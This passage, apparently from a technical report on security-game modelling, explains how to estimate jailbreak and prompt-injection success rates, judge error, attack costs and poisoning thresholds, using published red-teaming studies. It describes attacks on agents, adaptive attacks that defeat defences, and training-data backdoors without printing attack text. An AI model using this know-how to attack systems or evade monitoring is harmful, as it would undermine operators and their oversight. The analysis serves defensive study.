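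The success rate to use in a game depends on whether the attacker can retry. The one-attempt rate is roughly right if the operator closes the attacker's account after one failure, but if the attacker can retry at almost no cost, the appropriate rate is closer to the best-of-many rate.

### Why repetition depends on how cases differ

The chance of at least one success in K attempts can be calculated from the one-attempt rate p as 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ only if every case has the same chance of success. A one-attempt rate of 0.2 could mean that attacks succeed a fifth of the time on every case, or that they always succeed on a fifth of the cases and never on the rest. Both possibilities give the same expected result in an experiment with one attempt per case, but they lead to very different predictions for repeated attempts.

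| Attempts per case | Every case has a 0.2 chance | Chances vary from case to case | A fifth of cases always give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50 | Over 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

The column for varying chances assumes that many cases have a chance of success near zero and progressively fewer have higher chances (a Beta distribution with parameters 0.25 and 1). For a given average chance, any variation between cases lowers the success rate after several attempts, because the attacker wastes retries on cases where attacks almost never succeed, so the equal-chance column gives an upper bound.

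Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real data. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under many settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, so retrying helped far more.

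An operator can estimate the variation by attempting each case several times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a procedure:

1. Attempt each case n times and count the successes for each one.
2. Fit a Beta distribution to the counts. Its first parameter, α, is small when many cases are nearly immune.
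3. Predict the rate after N attempts from the measured rate after n attempts:

rate after N = 1 − (1 − rate after n) × (n/N)^α

For the varying cases in the table, α is 0.25 and the success rate after 10 attempts is 0.50. The formula predicts a rate of 1 − 0.50 × (10/50)^0.25 = 0.67 after 50 attempts, and the true value is 0.66. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for their baseline method. One of their attacks on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate after 15, so α can matter more than the one-attempt rate.

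Feng and colleagues caution that a fitted α applies only to the set of requests and the combination of attack, model and judge used to fit it. The formula also treats attempts as independent. An attacker who learns from failures should therefore succeed more often than it predicts, while retries should help less if the defender reacts to those failures.

Some attackers need a jailbreak to work reliably, not just once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if all k attempts work. The chance of five successes in a row is about 0.0003 if each attempt has a 0.2 chance of working in every case, but 0.2 if the jailbreak always works in a fifth of cases and never in the rest. For the same average success rate, variation between cases therefore helps an attacker who needs five successes in a row, although it hurts one who needs only a single success.

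### What counts as a success

The game multiplies the success probability by the attacker's gain, so an experiment should count only the event that produces the gain as a success. Many experiments count something easier. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They ran 50 requests on each of three small open models and judged the responses in three ways.

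| Evaluator | What it counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | No listed refusal phrase | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 62.7% |
| Language model with written criteria | A non-refusal that is specific and convincing enough | 2.7% |

Many of the responses neither refused nor helped the attacker. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. However, the classifier was stricter than the language model on the nested-fiction attack, giving it a success rate of 0% compared with the language model's 37.3%.

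Fifty unaltered requests, each sent to Llama 2 100 times, produced a similar spread. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. One author, reading the responses informally, judged the share to be about 42%. A modeler could therefore take either 1.0 or 0.42 as the success probability from the same transcripts.

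Attack success rates can mislead when the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published benchmark. By their reading, answering only one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's usage policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that answers the harmless requests raises the attack success rate without giving an attacker anything of value.

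Attack success rates differ by the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents that browse the web, separates attacks that only alter the agent's answer from attacks that change something in an application. Against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, answer attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks and application attacks on 7.90%, for an overall rate of 30.66%. An operator worried about unauthorised payments would overstate the risk almost fourfold by using the overall rate instead of the rate for application attacks.

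### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even with the right definition of success, a judge makes mistakes. Let a be the true success probability. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. A share a of the attempts are real successes, and the judge accepts TPR of those. The remaining 1 − a are failures, and it accepts FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate an experiment should report on average:

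expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can look different. Both systems have a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the expected rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. Their figures imply these error rates:

| | System A | System B |
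|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Solving the equation for a corrects the error:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, and the corrected estimate for system A is also 0.5. The correction needs separate error rates for each system, because using system A's rates on system B would give 0.73. Different attacks on one system also need separate error rates, since a judge may err more often on an attack that produces garbled text than on one that produces fluent text.

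Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to adjust for imperfect medical tests. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues also show that a judge overstates the true rate when that rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), and understates it above that point.

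Suppose people label 100 more of the operator's transcripts, 50 of them real successes and 50 failures. The judge accepts 45 of the successes and 5 of the failures, so its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.1. The corrected rates are then

- prompt injection: (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.375
- poisoning: (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.125

Although the judge treated both attacks alike, the correction lowers the estimate for prompt injection by a sixteenth and the estimate for poisoning by more than a third. Prompt injection now looks three times as likely to succeed as poisoning, rather than twice as likely, which is enough to change how the operator should best divide monitoring between them.

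#### How good real judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. Its false-positive rates on the two sets were 5.8% and 3.9%. The judge from JailbreakBench, a popular benchmark, gives a single verdict and did noticeably worse. The counts in the table below are calculated from the paper's percentages for the second set, which has 330 responses. The bottom row applies the same error rates to a hypothetical defence that stops 99% of attacks.

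| | JADES | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes accepted | 67 of 73 (92%) | 55 of 73 (75%) |
| Failures accepted | 10 of 257 (3.9%) | 30 of 257 (12%) |
| Reported rate, when the true rate is 22% | 23% | 26% |
| Expected rate, when the true rate is 1% | 5% | 12% |

Both judges come close to the true rate on Mu's data because the successes they miss partly offset the failures they mark as successes. Against a strong defence there are hardly any successes to miss, so nearly every attack the judge marks as a success is a false positive. However good the defence is, the expected uncorrected rate never falls below the judge's false-positive rate.

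Mu's error rates can't be used directly to correct the results of other experiments. The second set excludes outright refusals, so its failures are harder to recognise than usual. Mu also ran five of the six judges on the same language model to make the comparison fair, and they may behave differently on the models their designers chose. JADES's designers created one of the two sets, but JADES also came first on the other.

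The more attempts a judge scores per request, the more likely it is to report a false success. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. If its errors are independent and all 50 attempts at each request fail, it will still report at least one success for 39.5% of requests. At JADES's false positive rate of 3.9%, the figure would be 86%. An operator who reports the share of requests with at least one success should either correct for false positives attempt by attempt or have a person check each claimed success.

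### Small samples

The operator's 50 cases are a sample, and another 50 would probably have given a different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. For an observed rate r in n cases, with z = 1.96, it runs between

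[r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published results in April and May 2026 from a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AI systems completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in the April results (95% Wilson interval about 11% to 60%) and 6 of 10 in the May results (31% to 83%). A difference this large could easily arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.37), so the results do not establish that the success probability doubled.

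An attack that fails in every trial may still have a nonzero probability of success. If that probability is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, which is the highest probability still reasonably consistent with the result. For 50 trials, that limit is about 6%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports zero successes in a much larger test of output filtering, a defence in which ordinary program code checks each response before the user sees it. An automated attacker kept revising its attempts to extract secrets from a language model, but the filter let none through in 15,000 attacks. By the 3/n rule, the success probability per attack could still be as high as 0.02%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. The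 rule also covers only attacks like those in the test, and it requires independent trials, which successive revisions of one attack are not really.

Repeated attempts at the same cases add less information than they seem to. An operator who tries 50 documents 100 times each gets 5,000 results, which give a precise estimate of the success rate on those 50 documents but much weaker evidence about other documents.

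The judge's error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for this. It is built on the approximate variance of the corrected rate,

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration set. The division by (TPR − FPR)² shows why a poor judge is so costly: as the two rates approach each other, the interval widens without limit. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the operator's results are as follows.

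| | Prompt injection | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judged successes | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Raw rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 95% interval, ignoring judge error | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Corrected rate | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 95% interval, allowing for judge error | 0.19 to 0.56 | 0 to 0.30 |

The original 0.4 and 0.2 are both well inside the corrected intervals, so the operator could reasonably keep them as working figures, though it could not rule out that poisoning never works.

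More test cases would shrink only the first of the three variance terms. For poisoning, extra human effort is most useful for labelling failures, because (1 − a)² is large when a is small. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind before deciding how to divide the rest. Without correction, extra cases only make a biased estimate look more certain. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how often irrelevant changes to a response flipped a judge's verdict. It found narrow Wilson intervals for almost all the judges it tested and concluded that the errors were systematic rather than random.

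### Attacks fitted to the defence

The operator wrote its 50 documents in advance, so the experiment is a static test. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack in response. A Stackelberg game assumes that the attacker sees the defence before acting, so its success probability should come from an adaptive test.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so judge error does not explain the increase.

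Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers outperformed automated ones. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human contest collectively succeeded every time. The contest had more than 500 entrants, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it, so 100% is a best-of-many rate and not the success probability of a typical person. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken and not how much effort it would take. An operator who combined their success rates with the cost of a casual attempt would greatly overestimate how profitable attacks are.

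Later studies mostly found a change in the same direction, but its size varied widely. *BrowseSafe++* tested agents running on seven models. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. But the adaptive attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task and stopped at the first success, so repetition could account for part of the increase. The equal-chance formula gives the highest success rate that 64 independent repeats of the original injection could have achieved.

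| Model | Original injection, one attempt | Ceiling for 64 repeats | Adapted, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

Repetition alone could explain the whole increase for Claude Sonnet 5, but it cannot explain the results for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, even after allowing for sampling error in the one-attempt rates. Giving the unchanged injection 64 attempts as well would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of changing the injection.

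*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Averaged across defences on the small open model Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The increase on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked best in static tests had success rates of up to 50% against them under adaptive attack.

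At least one defence held up under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get round it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which works outside the language model and does not depend on the model to recognise an attack. The attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it under a standard attack, and 2.6% with it under the adaptive attack. The output filter that stopped all 15,000 attacks also works outside the model, while every defence tested alongside it that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The pattern is promising, but the Progent result comes from one hand-made adaptive attack, and a better one might succeed more often.

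A low success rate for adaptive attacks can also reflect a weak attacker. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates adaptive injections automatically, sometimes scored below the static attacks it started from. This is partly because blunt commands work better than subtle ones against a weak defence, and partly because the benchmark requires a newly written injection, so the search cannot fall back on an old one that works. Real attackers can reuse old injections, so an operator should use the highest success rate that any tested attack achieved, static or adaptive.

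No standard adjustment converts a static success rate into an adaptive one. Across these studies, the change ranged from a slight fall to a rise of more than 90 percentage points, depending on the defence. The operator's 0.4 measures how often 50 particular documents worked, and only an adaptive test could show how much higher the rate might go.

### From a rate to a game input

A security game needs an estimate of the attacker's probability of success at each level of effort against a specific defence, with an uncertainty interval. Nguyen and colleagues recommend something close to this, a curve showing how the share of goals achieved changes with the number of requests. For a game, the operator needs one such curve for each defence it might choose, as well as the cost to the attacker of each extra attempt.

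In the worked example, half the monitoring cuts the success probability of a single prompt injection attempt from 0.4 to 0.2. The benefit shrinks quickly if the attacker can keep trying and every attempt has the same chance of success.

| Attempts | Unmonitored | Half the monitoring | Reduction from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 10% |

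Monitoring that halves each attempt's chance of success therefore does little against a persistent attacker, unless the operator also limits retries, for example by blocking the source of any detected injection. If some documents never fool the agent, both columns rise more slowly. To measure how much more slowly, the operator would need to try each document several times.

The factor of one half is an assumption until the operator runs the test with the monitoring switched on. That test should let the attacker see how the monitoring works. A usable entry for the model might then read: prompt injection that triggers an unauthorised payment, half the monitoring, up to five adaptive attempts per document, success probability 0.5, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.65. Those numbers are fictional, but an entry in this form gives the modeler a range to use in the game and lets the next tester repeat the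 same test.

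## How attack costs are estimated and why they go out of date

A success probability applies to a stated amount of effort, and the attack cost is the price of that effort. Some modelers set this cost to zero instead of estimating it. *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Roy, Chhabra and colleagues, 2019) does this in a game where the defender switches at random between several classifiers. Because attacks cost nothing, the attacker never gives up. Roy and colleagues call this unrealistic, because a real attacker would abandon an attack that cost more than it gained, and the defender would then do better than the game predicts. Assuming zero cost is a tolerable worst case for one fixed defence, but it can change the recommended split between routes, as it did in the worked example.

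### What goes into the cost

The worked example gives prompt injection an attack cost of 5, or $5,000. That figure could arise as follows, again with fictional amounts.

| Component | Amount | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a method that works | $200,000 | Once |
| Expert hours to adapt it to this operator | $2,500 | Once per target |
| Computing | $200 | Every attempt |
| Accounts and access | $1,300 | Every attempt |
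| Expected punishment | $1,000 | Every attempt |

The last four rows add up to $5,000. Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, here a 1% chance of a loss the attacker values at $100,000. It is probably the hardest component to estimate, because it depends on where the attacker lives and what they have to lose.

The right-hand column matters as soon as the attacker can retry. Suppose it makes up to K attempts, each with success probability p, and stops at the first success. The average number of attempts is then

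(1 − (1 − p)ᴷ) / p

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, and the attacker can make up to K = 5 attempts but stops after the first success. It then makes 2.3 attempts on average. Preparation costs $2,500 and each attempt costs another $2,500, so the expected total is about $8,300, compared with $5,000 for a single attempt. Allowing five attempts raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.92, if every case is equally vulnerable, but raises the expected cost by only two thirds. An operator who multiplied $5,000 by five would have estimated the cost at $25,000.

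### One method, many targets

The $5,000 figure excludes the $200,000 cost of developing the method. An attacker who uses the method on many similar targets can spread that cost across them.

| Number of targets | Development cost per target | Total cost per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $205,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| 1,000 | $200 | $5,200 |

If the operator enters $205,000 in the game as the cost of prompt injection, the attack is never profitable, because the attacker's expected gain before costs is only $40,000 even when the agent is unmonitored. The operator would therefore put at least nine tenths of its monitoring on poisoning and expect no attack. But if it put exactly nine tenths there, an attacker who already had the method would earn $31,000 from prompt injection, and the operator would lose $36,000.

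The cost to enter depends on the decision the game describes. An attacker who already has a method should ignore its development cost when deciding whether to attack one more target, but an attacker deciding whether to develop the method compares that cost, $200,000, with the total profit from all the targets it expects to hit. At the operator's equilibrium split, each target like this one yields $10,300, so an attacker with no other route would need 20 of them to recover the development cost. It would need only six if nobody monitored for prompt injection.

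For most operators, the cost of one more attack is a better input than a cost that includes developing the method, because one operator's defence hardly affects whether somebody develops it. The exception is a system that nobody else runs, because an attacker whose method works only on that system must recover the whole development cost from it.

The research organisation RAND draws the same distinction in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing the theft of a model's learned parameters. Security specialists often judge an attack by its price, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code on a computer through its Chrome browser. RAND warns that a state with existing infrastructure pays far less per attack because it maintains such tools and reuses them.

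The number of times an attacker can use a tool depends partly on defenders. If there is a probability q at each use that somebody discovers the tool and fixes the flaw, the attacker can expect 1/q uses, and the development cost per use is $500,000 × q. Raising the chance of discovery from 2% to 20% cuts the expected uses from 50 to five and raises the cost of each from $10,000 to $100,000. Operators who detect attacks and report the flaw to the software's maker therefore make it more expensive to attack everyone else who runs that software.

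### Attackers with $1,000 and attackers with $1 billion

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they can devote to one operation.

| Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| Professional hacker looking for an easy target | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
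| Leading state-sponsored group | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| Most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from model weights to the techniques used to build models and kept the categories and budgets unchanged.

The budgets show what each attacker could spend, not what an attack costs. The richest attackers may pay the least for a given attack, since they already own the tools. They may also expect little punishment, because states can give their hackers legal cover. Insiders are hard to place on the scale because they have far less money than a syndicate but start with access that a syndicate would have to buy or steal.

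Averaging across such different attackers gives poor inputs. The mean of the five budgets is about $202 million, which is twenty times the fourth budget and a fifth of the last. Averaging can also mislead when costs vary less. Suppose nine in ten potential attackers would have to spend $50,000 on prompt injection, and the tenth only $5,000. The average cost is $45,500, which exceeds the $40,000 an attacker could gain from an unmonitored agent, so a game with one average attacker predicts no prompt injection. But one potential attacker in ten would make a profit of $35,000. The operator needs to model at least two types of attacker, each with its own cost.

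Costs sometimes differ less between attackers. In a survey by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes, so skill and money give the attacker less of an advantage.

RAND also published expert scores, from 1 to 5, for how likely an operation in each category is to carry out each kind of attack. The experts' instructions defined the score to include whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, so a game that used the score as a success probability and then subtracted an attack cost would count the cost twice. The scores also describe the most capable attacker in each category, and the experts disagreed more about the top two categories than about the others.

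### Costs measured in hours, accounts and computing

Measurements of attack cost usually cover only one component, such as expert time, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests on that subject. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the attacks would have cost about $33 and over $1,400.

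The two times measure different parts of the attacker's work. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes did not include developing the method. The second system required a new jailbreak, so most of the 7 hours may have gone into developing it. If somebody publishes that jailbreak and the developer does not fix it, the next attacker may also need only minutes.

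Neither of AISI's jailbreak times includes expected punishment, because AISI tests safeguards in partnership with the companies. Its staff are also experts, and it expects a novice to take far longer. A single time for each system doesn't show how much times would vary between experts. The times also can't safely be applied to other uses of a model, because AISI found that the same system could take much less time to jailbreak for requests outside biological misuse. It also found that systems with downloadable weights were very quick to break.

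Sun, Alpcan and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Strategic Game for Machine Learning as a Service*, counted the accounts banned when a cloud-hosted model was attacked. The attacker sends the model many queries to find a small change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. The defender bans suspicious accounts, using a security game built on measured detection rates to guide its choices. In tests on the researchers' own small cloud system, using five patterns of sending queries, this defence banned 6,152 accounts, compared with 1,020 for an earlier detector.

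That sixfold difference is a total over the five patterns. For queries sent at full speed, the new defence banned 1,633 accounts and the earlier one banned 754. For one of the slow patterns, the figures were 1,246 and 8. An attacker facing the earlier defence would prefer the slow pattern, so the total understates how much the new defence could raise the attacker's costs. But Sun and colleagues counted bans over a fixed period, not accounts used per successful attack, and a slow attacker may achieve less in that time.

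To convert the number of accounts into an attack cost for the game, the modeler also needs the price per account. At 10 cents each, 6,152 accounts cost about $615. If the provider requires a phone number for every account and that raises the price to $5, they cost $30,760. Both prices are invented, but the provider has some control over the actual price.

Computing can be the smallest part of an attack's cost. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that attackers can often generate inputs that fool a model using computing that grows only in proportion to the size of the job (linear time). He concludes that this gives attackers a computational advantage over defenders. His experiments mainly concerned computer vision and similar classifiers. For an attack on a language-model agent, the expert's time and the accounts may well cost more than the computing.

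### Poisoning and the wrong unit of cost

Researchers estimating the cost of training-data poisoning usually made the mistake of measuring the attacker's effort as a share of the training data, as in the game about vehicle networks. If success depended on that share, an attacker would need more poisoned data as the training set grew, so the largest models would be partly protected by their size.

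In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. AISI, which worked on the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, said in October 2025 that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

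Suppose 250 documents poison a small model and each costs $4 to write and place.

| Model's training data | Cost if the share matters | Cost if the number matters |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 times as much | $20,000 | $1,000 |

A modeler who assumed that an attacker must poison a constant share of the training data would overstate the cost of poisoning the larger model by a factor of 20. The poison's share of the larger model's data would also be 20 times smaller than its share of the smaller model's data, so a defender checking random samples would be less likely to find it.

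The main experiments tested a simple behaviour, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning, a later stage of training, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The study did not establish that 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code, or that 250 is enough for models far larger than 13 billion parameters. It also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data. If only one planted web page in ten reaches the training set, an attacker must plant 2,500 pages to get 250 into it.

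The 250 figure does not apply to the poisoning in the worked example, which targets the agent's document store. But the operator should check whether success depends on the number of planted documents, their share of the store, or whether one of them ranks first in a search.

### Why costs fall

Publishing an attack can immediately remove the work of developing it, as the 10-minute jailbreak illustrates. Automation replaces expert hours with computing. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 7 hours of expert work in AISI's earlier test may therefore be a poor guide to what a similar attack requires now.

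Attackers can also avoid the cost of accounts by running a model themselves. AISI reported in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. An attacker who downloads such a model has to pay for hardware, but faces no account bans and can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

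The computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability has also fallen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved it about every eight months for language models from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. This historical rate describes the computing needed for a given performance, and modelers should not use it in a game as the rate at which attack costs fall.

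#### Price per token or price per completed task

A fall in the price of a token does not mean an equal fall in the price of an attack. The cost that matters to an attacker is closer to

computing cost per success = tokens per attempt × price per token / success probability

A newer model might cost half as much per token but use many more tokens, as in this fictional comparison.

| | Older model | Newer model |
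|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 million | 6 million |
| Success probability | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Computing cost per success | $50 | $75 |

The cost of a success rose by 50% even though the price per token halved. Cost can also fall without a price cut. When AISI improved the instructions and tools around a model it was testing on cyber tasks, the model reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. At the same price per token, that reduces the cost of the same result by about 87%.

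The cost of a given attack may fall even while attackers spend more on AI. In 2026, AISI reported that larger token budgets increased success rates on cyber tasks and let agents solve harder ones, so an attacker may now choose to spend more. To measure a cost trend, the modeler should hold the task and the success probability fixed and track the lowest cost of achieving them with any model.

### Defences raise costs too

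Attack costs can also rise. The second system in AISI's comparison came later than the first and took far more work to break. AISI attributes such progress to additional safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. Greater capability alone did not seem to help, since AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack in data from a public attack competition.

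OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent figures for indirect prompt injection, the type of attack in the worked example. The model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the average number needed for a success rises from about 27 to about 476. If the cost per attempt stays the same, the expected cost of a success rises about eighteenfold.

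OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful cyber assistance in separate tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same calculation, an attacker would need about 12 attempts with Astra, up from between two and three with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI, Astra's developer, produced its prompt-injection figures using evaluations by GPT-Red, the automated attacker it trained Astra against. Other attackers may do better, and different attacks could be cheaper. OpenAI also reports how well Astra resists held-out attackers who get up to n attempts, which is more useful for a security game because the modeler can assign a cost to n attempts.

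How quickly a defender responds to new methods determines whether the cost of attacking its system rises or falls. A provider that hosts its own model can patch it against a published jailbreak, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The cost of attacking a downloaded model can therefore only fall as methods spread, unless whoever runs it adds protection.

### Giving a cost a date and a rate

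A cost estimate should carry the date on which it applied and a rate of change for each component. If a component costs c today and halves every h months, its cost after t months is

c × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the operator makes its $5,000 estimate in October 2026. The operator assumes that the price of computing halves every 8 months and that automation halves the expert hours needed every 12 months, while the costs of accounts and expected punishment stay the same.

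| Component | October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $200 | $71 | $25 |
| Expert hours | $2,500 | $1,250 | $625 |
| Accounts and access | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Expected punishment | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $5,000 | $3,621 | $2,950 |

The cost of computing falls by almost two thirds in the first year, but the total cost falls by only 28%. If the operator had assumed that the whole $5,000 would halve every 8 months, it would have predicted $1,768 after one year and $625 after two. The costs of accounts and punishment keep the total from falling below $2,300. The operator can raise this minimum by making accounts harder to obtain or attackers easier to identify.

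A component that rises has a doubling time instead, and its exponent has a plus sign. The rates are estimates, and past rates may not continue, so an operator should try both a faster and a slower rate.

Some cost changes are too sudden to describe with a rate. The $200,000 development cost can drop to zero as soon as somebody posts the method online, and the cost of adapting the method can jump when the operator replaces its model. The operator should therefore list the events that would make it redo the estimate early: a newly published attack on similar agents, a model update, or a change in how it issues and bans accounts.

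## How errors in the estimates change the equilibrium

Every estimate of a success probability or an attack cost is somewhat wrong, and the size of the error is a poor predictor of the harm it does. In the worked example, misestimating one attack's cost by $100 in one direction more than doubles the operator's loss, while the same error in the other direction adds almost nothing to it. Errors affect other kinds of equilibrium differently, and a few results barely change.

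### How a $100 error more than doubles the loss

The operator set x = 0.617 on the assumption that poisoning costs the attacker 2, or $2,000. At that split both attacks pay the attacker 10.33, the attacker breaks the tie by choosing prompt injection, and the operator expects to lose 15.3. If the true cost of poisoning is 1.9, poisoning pays 10.43, so the attacker switches to it and the operator's expected loss rises to 37.0. If the true cost is 2.1, poisoning pays only 10.23, so the attacker stays with prompt injection and the expected loss is still 15.3.

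An operator that knew the cost was 1.9 would have set x = 0.615 and lost 15.4. The regret, the extra loss from not knowing the true inputs, is therefore 21.6. If the true cost is 2.1, the regret is less than 0.1.

Errors in the other estimates work the same way. In each row below, the operator keeps x at 0.617 and only one input differs from its estimate.

| Input | Estimate | True value, attacker stays | Loss | True value, attacker switches | Loss |
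|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of poisoning | 2 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 37.0 |
| Success probability of poisoning | 0.20 | 0.19 | 15.3 | 0.21 | 38.9 |
| Cost of prompt injection | 5 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 37.0 |
| Success probability of prompt injection | 0.40 | 0.41 | 15.7 | 0.39 | 37.0 |

In the last two rows, if prompt injection is slightly more expensive or slightly less likely to succeed than the operator estimated, the operator's loss more than doubles because the attacker switches to a more damaging attack. A model update that made prompt injection a little harder could therefore leave the operator worse off, unless the operator also moved some monitoring to poisoning.

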